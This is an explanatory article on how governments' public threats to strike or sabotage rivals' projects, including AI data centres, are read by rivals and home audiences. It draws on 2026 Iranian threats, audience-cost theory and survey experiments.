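# How Rivals and Home Audiences Read Public Threats of Strikes and Sabotage

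## What a public threat of drastic action is, and who hears it

A public threat of drastic action is an open statement by a government, or by someone who speaks for it or is close to it, that it will bomb, sabotage or otherwise cripple a rival's project if the rival does or fails to do something. In 2026 such threats extended to the data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told the American broadcaster CNN in November, as Cook reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026). He meant data centres that American companies are building in the Middle East, which he said Iran could attack if the United States went back to war. It is unclear whom he wanted to reach, since he could have contacted Washington privately. Vice President JD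 Vance had written to him, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*, and Rezaei used the same interview to explain why he had not replied.

### The four parts of a threat

A public threat has a speaker, a condition, a harm and a target. Rezaei was the speaker, a new American attack on Iran was the condition, and an attack on the data centres was the harm. The target was the United States, because its government decides whether to attack Iran again. The harm can fall outside the target's territory. Many of these data centres are in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which could be struck because of a decision made in Washington.

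A condition also implies an assurance that the harm will not come if the target complies. A statement without a condition is closer to a declaration of intent. In March 2026 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) published a list of "Iran's new targets" that included cloud sites of Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An Al Jazeera article, republished by the Grenada Chronicle as *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), describes the list but mentions nothing the companies could do to get off it.

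People often mistake other kinds of statement, such as warnings, for threats. In a warning, the speaker describes a harm that they do not control. In June 2025 Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration, criticised the plan to build America's largest data centres within easy reach of Iranian drones and missiles (reported in Polish in Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej*, 2025). This was a warning because Pottinger had no control over whether Iran attacked.

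Speakers often attach a prediction to a threat, and a hearer can believe the threat but reject the prediction. Rezaei told CNN that the strikes would start an American economic crisis "even worse than the 1929 crisis". Iran can fire the missiles, but it can't ensure that a crash follows. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that about six analysts whom CNN consulted doubted that one would.

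A policy proposal recommends that someone else make a threat or take an action. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. None of the three could order the sabotage. They also made a claim about the present, that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" among AI superpowers. A reader in a rival capital could take either the proposal or the claim as a hint of official intentions, much as Chinese media read an American think-tank report as a threat.

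A declared doctrine is a government's standing public statement of when it will use force. It covers a class of conduct by any rival, whereas a threat usually concerns one dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "clearly communicated escalation ladders", meaning steps of increasing severity that rivals know in advance. A government that published such a ladder as its own policy would be declaring a doctrine. If it then told a named rival to halt a named project or face the next step, it would be making a threat.

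### Deterrence, compellence and early strikes

A deterrent threat is meant to keep the target from taking an action it has not yet begun. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that on 3 April 2026 an Iranian military spokesman, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened energy and technology sites across the region that had American shareholders if the United States struck Iranian power plants. The United States could comply by not striking the plants, and no outsider could then tell whether the threat was the reason.

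A compellent threat is meant to make the target stop or undo something. According to eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi*, President Trump threatened to strike Iranian civilian infrastructure unless the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane out of the Gulf, reopened by the end of a Tuesday. Iran could comply only by acting visibly before the deadline, so others would see it give way.

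One campaign can contain both deterrence and compellence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said in remarks carried by The Express Tribune (2026) that Iran was raising costs for the United States and the Gulf "to coerce them into ending their operations". That is compellence, whereas Zolfaghari's statement concerned American strikes that had not yet happened. Threats against AI projects can also involve both. Hendrycks and colleagues write of deterrence, but they also say that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. A state that demanded an end to one of those projects would be trying to compel its rival, unless it objected only to a later stage that the rival had not reached.

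A threat may be to strike early. A pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an attack that the striker believes is imminent, as when an air force sees enemy bombers fuelling and hits the runway first. A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the United States, which in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Sabotage to keep a rival from building superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would also be preventive. The case for it would rest on a forecast, which the rival can dispute more easily than the presence of bombers on a runway. Rezaei and Zolfaghari threatened retaliation rather than an early strike.

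### Resolve and credibility

Resolve is a speaker's willingness to bear the costs of carrying out a threat. Credibility is the target's belief that the speaker will carry out the threat if its condition is met. A target may therefore disbelieve a determined leader or give in to one who is bluffing.

Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, models an ultimatum as a simple game. Leader B holds a prize worth 1 that Leader A wants. If A does nothing, A gets 0 and B keeps the prize. If A issues an ultimatum, B can concede the whole prize or resist. If B resists, A must either fight, for a payoff Tomz calls warA, or back down, for a payoff *d* that represents the political reaction at home. If warA is −0.3, for example, A would rather fight than back down when *d* is −0.5, but would back down when *d* is −0.1. B has to guess which payoff is higher for A. If B believes warA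 is greater than *d*, the threat is credible, and B concedes unless the prize is worth a war. If B believes the reverse, B treats the ultimatum as a bluff and resists.

The value of warA includes A's chance of winning, so A's ability matters as well as its will. Andreas Krieg, who teaches security studies at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that he took Rezaei's threat seriously, but distinguished Iran's ability to cause significant disruption from an ability "to systematically destroy the Gulf's digital infrastructure". Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) pointed to IRGC attacks on commercial data centres and concluded that the threat to Stargate UAE, the large AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, was "not mere rhetoric". Earlier strikes are good evidence of Iran's ability, but weaker evidence that it would accept the consequences of hitting a much more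 valuable site.

### The audiences

The rival government wants to know whether the speaker can commit his state, whether that state would carry out the threat, and whether complying would avert the harm. If officials expect the strike whatever they do, they have no reason to comply.

The rival's public wants to know what it could lose in the quarrel. Rezaei addressed this when he told CNN that no American family's investments and wealth would escape. TASS's *Iran to strike regional AI data centers if US resumes war* reports that the interview was his first with a Western outlet since he took office in August. But a threat puts less pressure on a public that would not miss the target. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) described social media users who responded by sarcastically offering him data centres in their own communities. Nobody verified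 who those users were, and most were probably joking, but the dislike behind the jokes is real. Earlier that month, voters had favoured restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

The speaker's own public listens for firmness and for signs that a war is coming. Iranians were living with a currency crisis and record inflation when Rezaei said their country would not surrender.

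Officials and legislators on the speaker's side are often the main audience for warnings and proposals. They need to know whether a statement is policy and what they must prepare or pay for. Pottinger, for example, wanted Congress to make American companies that build data centres in the Gulf contribute $3 billion a year towards defending those centres. A White House spokeswoman answered that the president remained fully committed to the Gulf deals.

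Allies and host states ask whether they will suffer for another country's decision. Krieg thought Rezaei's warning was aimed "as much at Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as at Washington", since it gave Gulf governments a reason to talk the United States out of another offensive. These governments can also prepare for an attack. Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* reports that the UAE was preparing air defences around the Abu Dhabi site after the April threat.

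Iran has sought the attention of companies and investors, who want to know whether to keep building. In March the IRGC named 17 American firms and the Emirati AI company G42 as potential targets. In October the state broadcaster Press TV stressed in English that billions in investments were at risk, in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026). Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf’s tech infrastructure* (2026) noted that Meta paused its work on a Gulf subsea cable in March. Iranian drones had hit data centres in the region by then, so the pause is little evidence of the effect of threats alone.

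### The speakers

Speaker authority is how far the person speaking can order, or commit others to, the action named. From most to least, with some overlap lower down:

- A head of state can usually order the strike, or come close to it. Trump could set Iran a deadline and send aircraft when it passed.
- A military spokesman relays the position of people who give orders, so hearers need to know which people. Tom's Hardware called Zolfaghari an IRGC spokesman, while a post in the same article credited the message to the spokesman of Khatam al-Anbiya Headquarters, an Iranian military command.
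- A former official commands nothing but still knows those who do. Foreign listeners may suspect that he is passing on what serving officials say in private.
- A think-tank analyst can commit nobody, though a government that controls its own research institutes may find that hard to believe of another country's.
- A company executive can decide what the company builds and sells, and has no say over missiles.
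- A campaigner can only urge others to act.

Rezaei belongs between the head of state and the spokesman. He holds a senior security post, but he did not name a specific site to CNN or say that anyone had ordered an attack.

### Why data centres

The data centres behind the most advanced AI are few, large, costly and impossible to move. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, with estimates for eleven frontier sites in the United States and China. One of them, in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. An attacker can disable a site by cutting off its power, cooling or network connection, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank,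 notes that the cooling units, generators and turbines are exposed. In the Gulf, Iranian drones are cheap compared with Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project within their range. Military use adds a motive, and Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the Gulf sites serve its armed forces as well as civilian customers. Ordinary cloud computing is harder to cripple. The six Gulf monarchies have about 115 data centres, and when Iranian drones damaged Amazon's sites in March, the company moved the work to other regions.

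The five statements below come from 2025 and 2026. None of the speakers named a main audience, so the audiences in the last column are inferred from the outlet and the wording.

| Statement | Speaker | Condition | Harm | Likely main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei to CNN, November 2026 (Cook): deterrent threat | Senior security official | The United States resumes military strikes on Iran | Attacks on US-linked data centres in the Middle East | American public and investors |
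| Zolfaghari's video, April 2026 (IBTimes UK): deterrent threat | Military spokesman | The United States strikes Iranian power plants | Destruction of energy and technology sites with American shareholders | American government |
| Trump on the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 (eWeek): compellent threat | Head of state | Iran does not reopen the strait by the deadline | Strikes on civilian infrastructure | Iranian government |
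| MAIM, 2025 (Hendrycks and colleagues): policy proposal | Authors outside government | A state makes a bid for AI dominance | Sabotage by rival states, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres | American officials and legislators |
| Pottinger on Gulf data centres, June 2025 (Parkiet): warning | Former official | American companies build within Iran's reach | Drone and missile attacks by Iran or its proxies | Congress and the White House |

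## Why saying it in public might make a threat believable

A government that means to bomb a rival's laboratory can issue the same statement as one that is bluffing. Both want the rival to give way, so both have a reason to sound determined. The rival knows this and discounts what it hears. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes the general problem that people cannot credibly reveal private information when others know they would gain by bluffing. One way around this is to make the threat in public, where backing down would hurt the speaker.

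### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that has the same direct consequences for the speaker whether or not it is sincere. Listeners can still learn from it when the speaker has no reason to lie. Two friends arranging to meet believe each other about the place because neither gains from misleading the other. But someone making a threat gains if the rival believes a lie, so the rival looks for a costly signal, which is a statement or act whose consequences would deter an insincere speaker from imitating it.

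The political scientist Robert Jervis drew an early version of this distinction in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, Jervis separated signals, which a state can send with little effort, from indices, which are too demanding or too much a part of the state's make-up to fake. "We are ready to strike" is a signal. The number of working missiles a country has within range is an index, and so is a fuel shortage that would stop its army after a week, though no government would choose to reveal it. Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices. An army can, for example, park dummy launchers where satellites will photograph them.

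A public threat is a signal made of words, so by itself it proves little. It becomes stronger evidence only if making it in public changes what the speaker will later want to do.

### Schelling on binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat: "The power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows how much the buyer values the house, so the buyer's refusal to pay more is unconvincing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the bet and truthfully says he won't pay more, so the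 seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

A public declaration can commit a speaker as a bet would, if the speaker would lose an intolerable amount of prestige by going back on it and the other side knows this. Schelling thought national representatives often prepare for negotiations with public statements "calculated to arouse a public opinion that permits no concessions". Union officials do something similar by persuading their members that management could pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would bring back less. Management then sees that the officials could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted to.

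Threats often need this kind of commitment because the threatener would rather not carry them out. A government may expect to lose more from a war than from letting its rival's project go ahead, so it has no incentive to attack, even after the rival defies it. But it does have an incentive to commit itself in advance to attacking if the rival defies it, because if the rival believes the commitment and complies, the government never has to attack.

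Schelling acknowledged that this can go wrong. Two sides can commit at the same time to incompatible positions. The target can also carry out the forbidden act before the threat is made, leaving nothing to deter. Showing disbelief protects the target only if it does so before the threatener commits, because afterwards, Schelling wrote, "it does no good to be incredulous".

Staking a reputation also requires an audience that can see both the demand and the outcome. This makes it harder to commit to covert sabotage than to an air strike. If a leader promises to bomb a data centre and then does nothing, anyone with a satellite photograph can see the building is still standing. A leader who promised covert sabotage could hint that it had already happened, and voters could not check.

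### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as moving troops to a border, and the money is gone whatever the rival does. A leader can also tie hands by doing something that harms the leader only if the rival resists and the leader then backs down. A public threat ties a leader's hands if people at home would punish the leader for backing down.

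Sinking costs, in its pure form, shows that the speaker cares enough to spend, but it doesn't change whether they would rather fight or give in. Tying hands makes retreat worse, so a leader who would have backed down last week may prefer to fight this week.

Real actions often cost a state money and also make fighting more attractive to it. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation does both, because the state pays for the extra troops whatever the outcome, and those troops improve its chance of winning. Because his model includes both effects, some leaders bluff in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour alone, whereas in Fearon's 1997 model they never do.

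Quek classifies costs by when the speaker pays them and whether they depend on the speaker's later conduct, which yields two further mechanisms:

- Instalment costs fall due in the future whether or not the speaker carries out the threat. Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory sinks a cost, and maintaining it adds instalments. Quek estimates that one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. A rival has to guess whether the payments will continue.
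- Reducible costs are paid at the outset, but the speaker can recover some of them by carrying out the threat. A state might pay for an invasion force and expect to recoup the money from the oilfield it has threatened to seize.

Rezaei's interview with CNN required almost no sacrifice from Iran. If his threat was any more convincing than a bluff, it had to be because he or his government would suffer later for not following through.

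### Fearon's argument, premise by premise

An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home for making a threat and then backing down, compared with never having made it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, uses essentially this definition. The definition excludes support lost because of the dispute's outcome. A president who lets a rival finish a weapon may lose votes because the weapon now exists, even without having made a threat, so the audience cost is only the additional support lost for failing to carry out a threat.

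*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who are unwilling to fight therefore have a reason to back down early, so each side can treat the other's staying in as some evidence that it is willing to fight.

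The public must notice both the threat and the retreat. This is easier when a leader names a target and a deadline than when he warns of "grave consequences". Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that leaders have good reason to stay vague, because they use a crisis partly to learn how much risk the rival will run, and committing too early may lead them into an unnecessary war. After a vague threat, a leader can say that the rival's act was of a different type from the one he warned about, or that a boycott of its Olympic Games was the response he had promised. To support the claim that the public notices, researchers would need to show that citizens knew the threat's condition before the crisis ended and recognised the outcome as a retreat. A survey that tells people both things can't establish that they would have noticed for themselves.

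The public must also punish a leader who backs down. Tomz sets out three ways citizens might react. They might disapprove because a broken threat damages the country's reputation or suggests incompetence. They might not mind, either because they accept bluffing as a reasonable tactic or because they care only about how the crisis ended. Or they might reward the leader for trying before conceding. A clean test would compare two leaders in the same crisis with the same result, one who threatened and retreated and one who stayed out, but historical cases don't come in such pairs. Leaders who expect punishment will also avoid empty threats, so the largest audience costs may never be observed. Researchers therefore turned to survey experiments.

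Such a test has to separate dislike of inconsistency from dislike of the policy, because a public that wanted war all along will be angry at a retreat whether or not the leader made a threat. It also has to measure how the public reacts to war. Once the rival has resisted, the leader can no longer stay out and must choose between retreat and war, and a public that hates broken threats may hate a war with heavy losses more. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, therefore set out to study presidential approval after each way a crisis can end.

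The third premise is that the leader cares about the domestic reaction to backing down. A fall in approval that fades in a month will not alter a decision about war. In a democracy, the evidence would have to show that the fall threatens something the leader values, such as re-election or a bill in the legislature. In an authoritarian state, it would have to identify the generals or party officials who could remove the leader, and show that they would hold a retreat against him. The best proof would be private papers, written before the decision, in which the leader weighed how backing down would affect him at home. Memoirs written afterwards are weaker evidence, because keeping a promise sounds better than most other reasons for a war, which gives leaders a motive to claim it.

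Finally, the rival's officials must believe that the speaker's public is watching, that it will punish retreat, and that the speaker fears this punishment. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments read democratic politics this way. Evidence that a rival holds these beliefs would have to come from its own records and show its officials citing the speaker's position at home as a reason to take the threat seriously. Compliance alone is not enough, because the rival may have complied out of fear of the speaker's missiles.

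If all four premises hold, Fearon's model implies that observable differences in military strength and in the value of the stakes do not directly affect which side backs down once the crisis has begun, because both leaders took them into account before entering it. The side that can generate larger audience costs is less likely to back down. Fearon expected that side usually to be a democracy, and therefore expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly. But a leader can also become locked into a fight that was not worth having at the start. If this happens to both leaders before either learns how determined the other is, war can result.

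### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. State A can demand that State B close a laboratory and threaten to bomb it if B refuses. A may be resolute or irresolute, and only A knows which. If A says nothing, both states get 0. If A makes the threat and B complies, either type of A gains 50 and B loses 40. If B resists, A must attack or back down. If A attacks, a resolute A gains 10, an irresolute A loses 20, and B loses 100. If A backs down, B loses nothing and A loses *a*, its audience cost. Before hearing anything, B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is resolute.

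Suppose first that *a* is below 20. If B resists, a resolute A attacks, and an irresolute A backs down because losing *a* is better than losing 20. B therefore chooses between a certain loss of 40 if it complies and a chance of losing 100 if it resists. It should comply if the chance that A is resolute is above 40%, resist if it is below 40%, and be indifferent at 40%.

If every irresolute A made the threat, B would learn nothing from it, would still put the chance that A is resolute at 30%, and would resist. But B would always comply if only resolute As made the threat, so an irresolute A would then gain by bluffing. In equilibrium, an irresolute A bluffs some of the time, with probability 0.64. In 100 such crises, all 30 resolute As threaten and about 45 of the 70 irresolute ones bluff. B therefore hears about 75 threats, of which 30, or 40%, are sincere. At 40%, B is indifferent between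 complying and resisting.

B's behaviour must in turn leave the irresolute A indifferent between bluffing and saying nothing. If B resists with probability *r*, a bluff gains 50 with probability 1 − *r* and loses *a* with probability *r*. A is indifferent when 50(1 − *r*) = *ar*, which gives *r* = 50/(50 + *a*). With an audience cost of 10, B resists 83% of the time. With no audience cost, B always resists, so the threat is worthless. The probabilities describe each side's uncertainty about what the other will do, rather than governments choosing at random.

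As long as the audience cost stays below 20, raising it leaves B's belief that A is resolute at 40% after a threat. B still gives way more often, because A now loses more if it bluffs and then backs down, so less resistance from B is enough to limit bluffing.

When the penalty for backing down is above 20, even an irresolute A prefers attacking, at −20, so either type would carry out the threat. If B understands this, it expects to lose 100 by resisting and complies. Both types can then make the threat safely. The threat is fully credible but reveals nothing about A's original resolve, so B still thinks there is only a 30% chance that A wanted to fight in the first place. It works entirely through commitment, which changes what a state will do, and not through signalling, which reveals what the state already wanted. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars of international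 relations had often confused the two.

If B does not understand A's politics, it still expects an irresolute A to back down. It puts the chance of an attack at 30%, so it resists, preferring an expected loss of 30 to the certain loss of 40 from giving in. An irresolute A that expected B to give in must then attack, and in the war that neither wanted, A loses 20 and B loses 100.

| Audience cost | Chance that an irresolute A threatens | B's belief, after a threat, that A is resolute | Chance that B resists a threat | Overall chance of an attack |
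|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 40% | 91% | 27% |
| 10 | 64% | 40% | 83% | 25% |
| 19 | 64% | 40% | 72% | 22% |
| 25, and B understands | 100% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 25, and B does not understand | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The same numbers help explain another of Fearon's 1997 results, that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands carries a greater risk of war. If A sinks costs through a mobilisation that lowers its payoff by 10 whatever happens, rather than facing an audience cost of 10, B resists 80% of the time. A resolute A can then expect a payoff of 8, compared with about 17 with the audience cost. A resolute A never backs down, so it never incurs the audience cost, but it always bears the loss from mobilising. The overall chance of an attack is slightly higher with tied hands, at 25% compared with 24%.

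Bluffing is still possible in the example because the size of the audience cost is fixed. A leader who could choose the size, and who trusted B to understand it, would set it above 20. That leader would have to be very confident that a foreign government understood the politics of the leader's own country.

### The case for threatening in private

Publicity makes retreat harder for the rival as well. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, models a crisis in which both governments have a domestic audience. A leader who gives in to a public demand is seen surrendering to a foreign power. If the demand is private, he can comply and present the change as his own idea. A private threat is less credible, because the sender risks little by bluffing, but it is easier to obey. Kurizaki finds that a private threat can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one.

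In the laboratory example, suppose that 15 of the 40 that B loses by complying is humiliation at home, and that B avoids this loss if nobody hears about the demand. B then loses only 25 by complying in private, so it will comply if the chance of an attack is above 25%. It already thinks there is a 30% chance that A is resolute, so it gives way, even though it learns nothing from the letter because every irresolute A would send the same one. The public threat with an audience cost of 10 would have succeeded only 17% of the time. The private threat's advantage depends on B's starting belief. If B had put the chance that A was resolute at 20%, it would have ignored the letter.

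Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada, which the United States and Britain settled in 1903. Schelling had already noted that if only one side has a public to which it can pledge its reputation, the other may try to exclude that public from the talks. If both sides fear that they will bind themselves to incompatible demands, they may agree on secrecy.

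Kurizaki's argument explains why a rival might prefer to yield in private, but not why it would learn anything from a private message, which a bluffer could also send. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* discusses a case in which Germany told Russia its position through diplomatic channels. German leaders staked no reputation before their own public and took no action with an explicit cost. Their statements were also so noncommittal that being caught in a bluff would hardly have embarrassed them abroad. Neither sunk costs nor audience costs can explain any influence such a message has.

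One explanation is that diplomats expect to meet again. Trager, in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, credits the political scientist Anne Sartori with the argument that a state's need to keep its bargaining reputation makes its threats more credible. A government caught bluffing will have more trouble persuading the same rival later, even if voters never hear about the bluff. This should work best between governments that expect many more disputes and place some value on their word. Trager also warns that between bitter adversaries, threats without direct costs sometimes cannot change what the other side believes.

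The choice between public and private threats also depends on what the speaker wants. A government obeys a deterrent threat by not acting, which nobody can see, so publicity adds less humiliation than it would with a compellent threat. Even when a threat is private, compliance can be hard to hide. A government can quietly shelve the plans for a data centre, but it can hardly shut down one that draws 750 megawatts without anybody noticing, so it would need a technical excuse that people believed.

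By this reasoning, making the threat on CNN had less of a downside for Rezaei than making a compellent demand there would have. But a private reply to Vance would have avoided any appearance that the American government was yielding to Iran. Whether the publicity helped him depends on whether Iranians, or the officials around him, would punish him for making an empty threat, and on whether Washington thought they would.

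Comparing public and private threats requires a record of both. Newspapers report public threats, but records of private ones often stay in closed files for decades. Private threats that fail are more likely to become known, because the speaker may repeat them in public or carry them out, while those that succeed may leave no visible trace. A researcher who counted only the known cases would therefore tend to underrate how well private threats work.

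## Whether home audiences punish leaders who back down

Snyder and Borghard cite a statistical test of how leaders fared after making empty threats, which gave no sign that audience costs add to the punishment of democratic leaders. But such tests can understate audience costs, because leaders who expect heavy punishment can choose not to bluff. Suppose that ten presidents would each lose 30 points of approval by backing down from a threat, and ten others would each lose 4. If the first ten foresee this and never bluff, every empty threat on record comes from a president who lost 4 points. A historian who averaged the record would put the audience cost at 4 points, when the true average is 17.

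Researchers have also compared how often democracies and dictatorships get their way in disputes, on the theory that democracies face larger audience costs. Snyder and Borghard object that democracies may do better for other reasons, such as choosing their targets more carefully. They also cite a review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, who found that in many disputes in the standard databases, no leader made a threat of the relevant kind.

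A survey experiment avoids the bias that arises because real leaders choose when to make threats. The researcher invents a crisis and randomly assigns respondents to read either that the leader made a threat and then backed down or that the leader stayed out. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a gap in approval measures the effect of the empty threat. The drawback is that respondents are judging an imaginary leader in a crisis described in a few sentences.

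### Tomz's experiment

In 2004 Tomz ran an online survey of 1,127 American adults, a random sample of the national population. Everyone read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbour. He randomly varied the background, including the attacker's strength, motives and political system, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and prosperity, so that the result would not depend on any one detail. Half the respondents then read that the president stayed out of the conflict, and the other half that the president threatened to use force and did not follow through. The attacker conquered its neighbour in both versions, so both groups had equal reason to resent the outcome.

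Of the people who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out. Tomz therefore estimates the audience cost at 16 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 22.

Tomz also varied how far the president escalated before backing down, and found that the public penalty grew with escalation. But Trager and Vavreck note that, in his data, adding a display of force to a verbal threat made no detectable difference, and the penalty grew only once American forces had begun fighting. If a president cannot increase the penalty before fighting begins, most of the signalling in Fearon's 1994 model cannot happen.

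Tomz found audience costs throughout the population, and especially among politically active citizens, whom a president has more reason to fear.

### Retreat compared with war

In the second of two surveys, Trager and Vavreck compared how much home audiences punish leaders for backing down with how much they punish them for going to war. Tomz did not make this comparison.

Their first survey, of 10,400 people in late 2006, tested the wording of the threat. In the scenario, a foreign government massed troops on the border of a smaller country and later invaded, and the United States never used force. When the president had said from the start that the country would stay out, 40% approved. When he had said that the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion, 25% approved. When he had said that the American military would protect the smaller country, 16% approved. A president can therefore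 raise the audience cost from 15 points to 24 by wording the threat more specifically.

The second survey, of 2,500 people in October 2008, added scenarios in which the foreign government conceded, the United States won a war, or the United States lost one. Each war lasted a year and killed more than 4,000 American troops. Approval was 55% for a president who made the specific threat and won the war, 40% for one who lost it, and 24% for one who backed down. A president who cared only about approval would do better to fight a war he was sure to lose than to retreat. In the example of State A and its rival's laboratory, this is the case where even an irresolute A attacks.

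That comparison probably makes war look better than it should. Respondents read in a few seconds that 4,000 soldiers had died, whereas a real public would live through a year of casualties. A president also has reasons besides his approval rating to avoid a losing war. Approval for staying out was 35%, slightly below the figure for losing a war. That result fits badly with most models of crises, although the difference was too small to rule out chance.

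The president's party affected how people judged wars but had no detectable effect on the audience cost. When a war was lost, 53% disapproved of a Republican president and 34% of a Democrat. Trager and Vavreck suggest that voters expect Republicans to be more willing to fight, so they suspect a Republican of choosing a needless war and assume that a Democrat had no alternative. Among independents, 65% disapproved of a Democrat who stayed out, compared with 23% for a Republican, but only 47 independents read those versions.

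### Breaking a promise to stay out

If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a leader who promises not to fight and then fights. In 1861, Abraham Lincoln declared that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, then authorised an attack in Virginia within four months. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested the idea on 2,226 people recruited in summer 2014 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people for small online tasks. They kept Tomz's invasion scenario and divided respondents into six groups of about 370.

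Approval was 51% when the president kept a promise to stay out, but 29% when he stayed out after threatening to intervene, a loss of 22 points. It was 53% when he carried out a threat to intervene, but 41% when he intervened after promising to stay out, a loss of 12 points. In each comparison, the president took the same action and only his earlier statement differed. A preference for war or for peace does not easily explain both losses, so they are good evidence that people disapprove of leaders breaking their word.

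Respondents may have punished the president less for joining a war because they assumed he had received new information. They were 8 points more likely to believe this when he went in unexpectedly than when he pulled out. Some may also have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". The sample was unusually young, with 86% of respondents under 44, compared with 44% of American adults, but Levy and colleagues got similar results when they analysed subgroups separately.

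### Excuses that reduce the cost

Levy and colleagues told another group that the president had made the same threat but backed down because of new information that involvement was not in the national interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval in this group was 65%, 36 points higher than for an unexplained retreat and 14 points higher than for never having made the threat.

They took the wording from an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in which 39% approved of a president who retreated with this excuse and 33% approved of one who never got involved. The difference could have been due to chance. Levy and colleagues later tested the two parts of the excuse separately and found that new intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty for backing down, with new intelligence having a slightly larger effect.

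Excuses for backing down seem to work even on partisan opponents. During the 2016 transition from Barack Obama to Donald Trump, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran an experiment in which the leader was Trump, Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the punishment by saying that the retreat was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this excuse from him.

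Trager and Vavreck tested an excuse that did not reduce the audience cost. The president in their study said that using force was not in American interests at the time and that he would use diplomatic leverage instead. This excuse offered no new fact or expert support, but that may not be why it failed, since the phrase that worked for Evers and colleagues seems to have offered neither. Some excuses can remove much or all of the audience cost, but the evidence does not settle which ones work.

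| Experiment | Respondents | Result for staying out | Result for backing down | Change due to the threat and retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomz, 2004 | 1,127 | 33% disapprove | 49% disapprove | 16 points worse |
| Trager and Vavreck, 2006, vague threat | 10,400 in the whole survey | 40% approve | 25% approve | 15 points worse |
| Same survey, specific threat | As above | 40% approve | 16% approve | 24 points worse |
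| Trager and Vavreck, 2008, specific threat | 2,500 in the whole survey | 35% approve | 24% approve | 11 points worse |
| Levy and colleagues, 2014, no excuse | 2,226 in the whole survey | 51% approve | 29% approve | 22 points worse |
| Same survey, new information | As above | 51% approve | 65% approve | 14 points better |

Excuses should work less well in a real crisis than in a survey, because the opposition and the press would dispute the president's account. But a leader who had threatened to strike a rival's AI laboratory would be in a good position to make an excuse. Intelligence about such a project is mostly secret, so voters could not check a claim that the project had turned out to be less advanced than first thought. Because this excuse would protect the leader from voters, it would also make the original threat less binding, and the rival could foresee that.

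### Inconsistency, belligerence and competence

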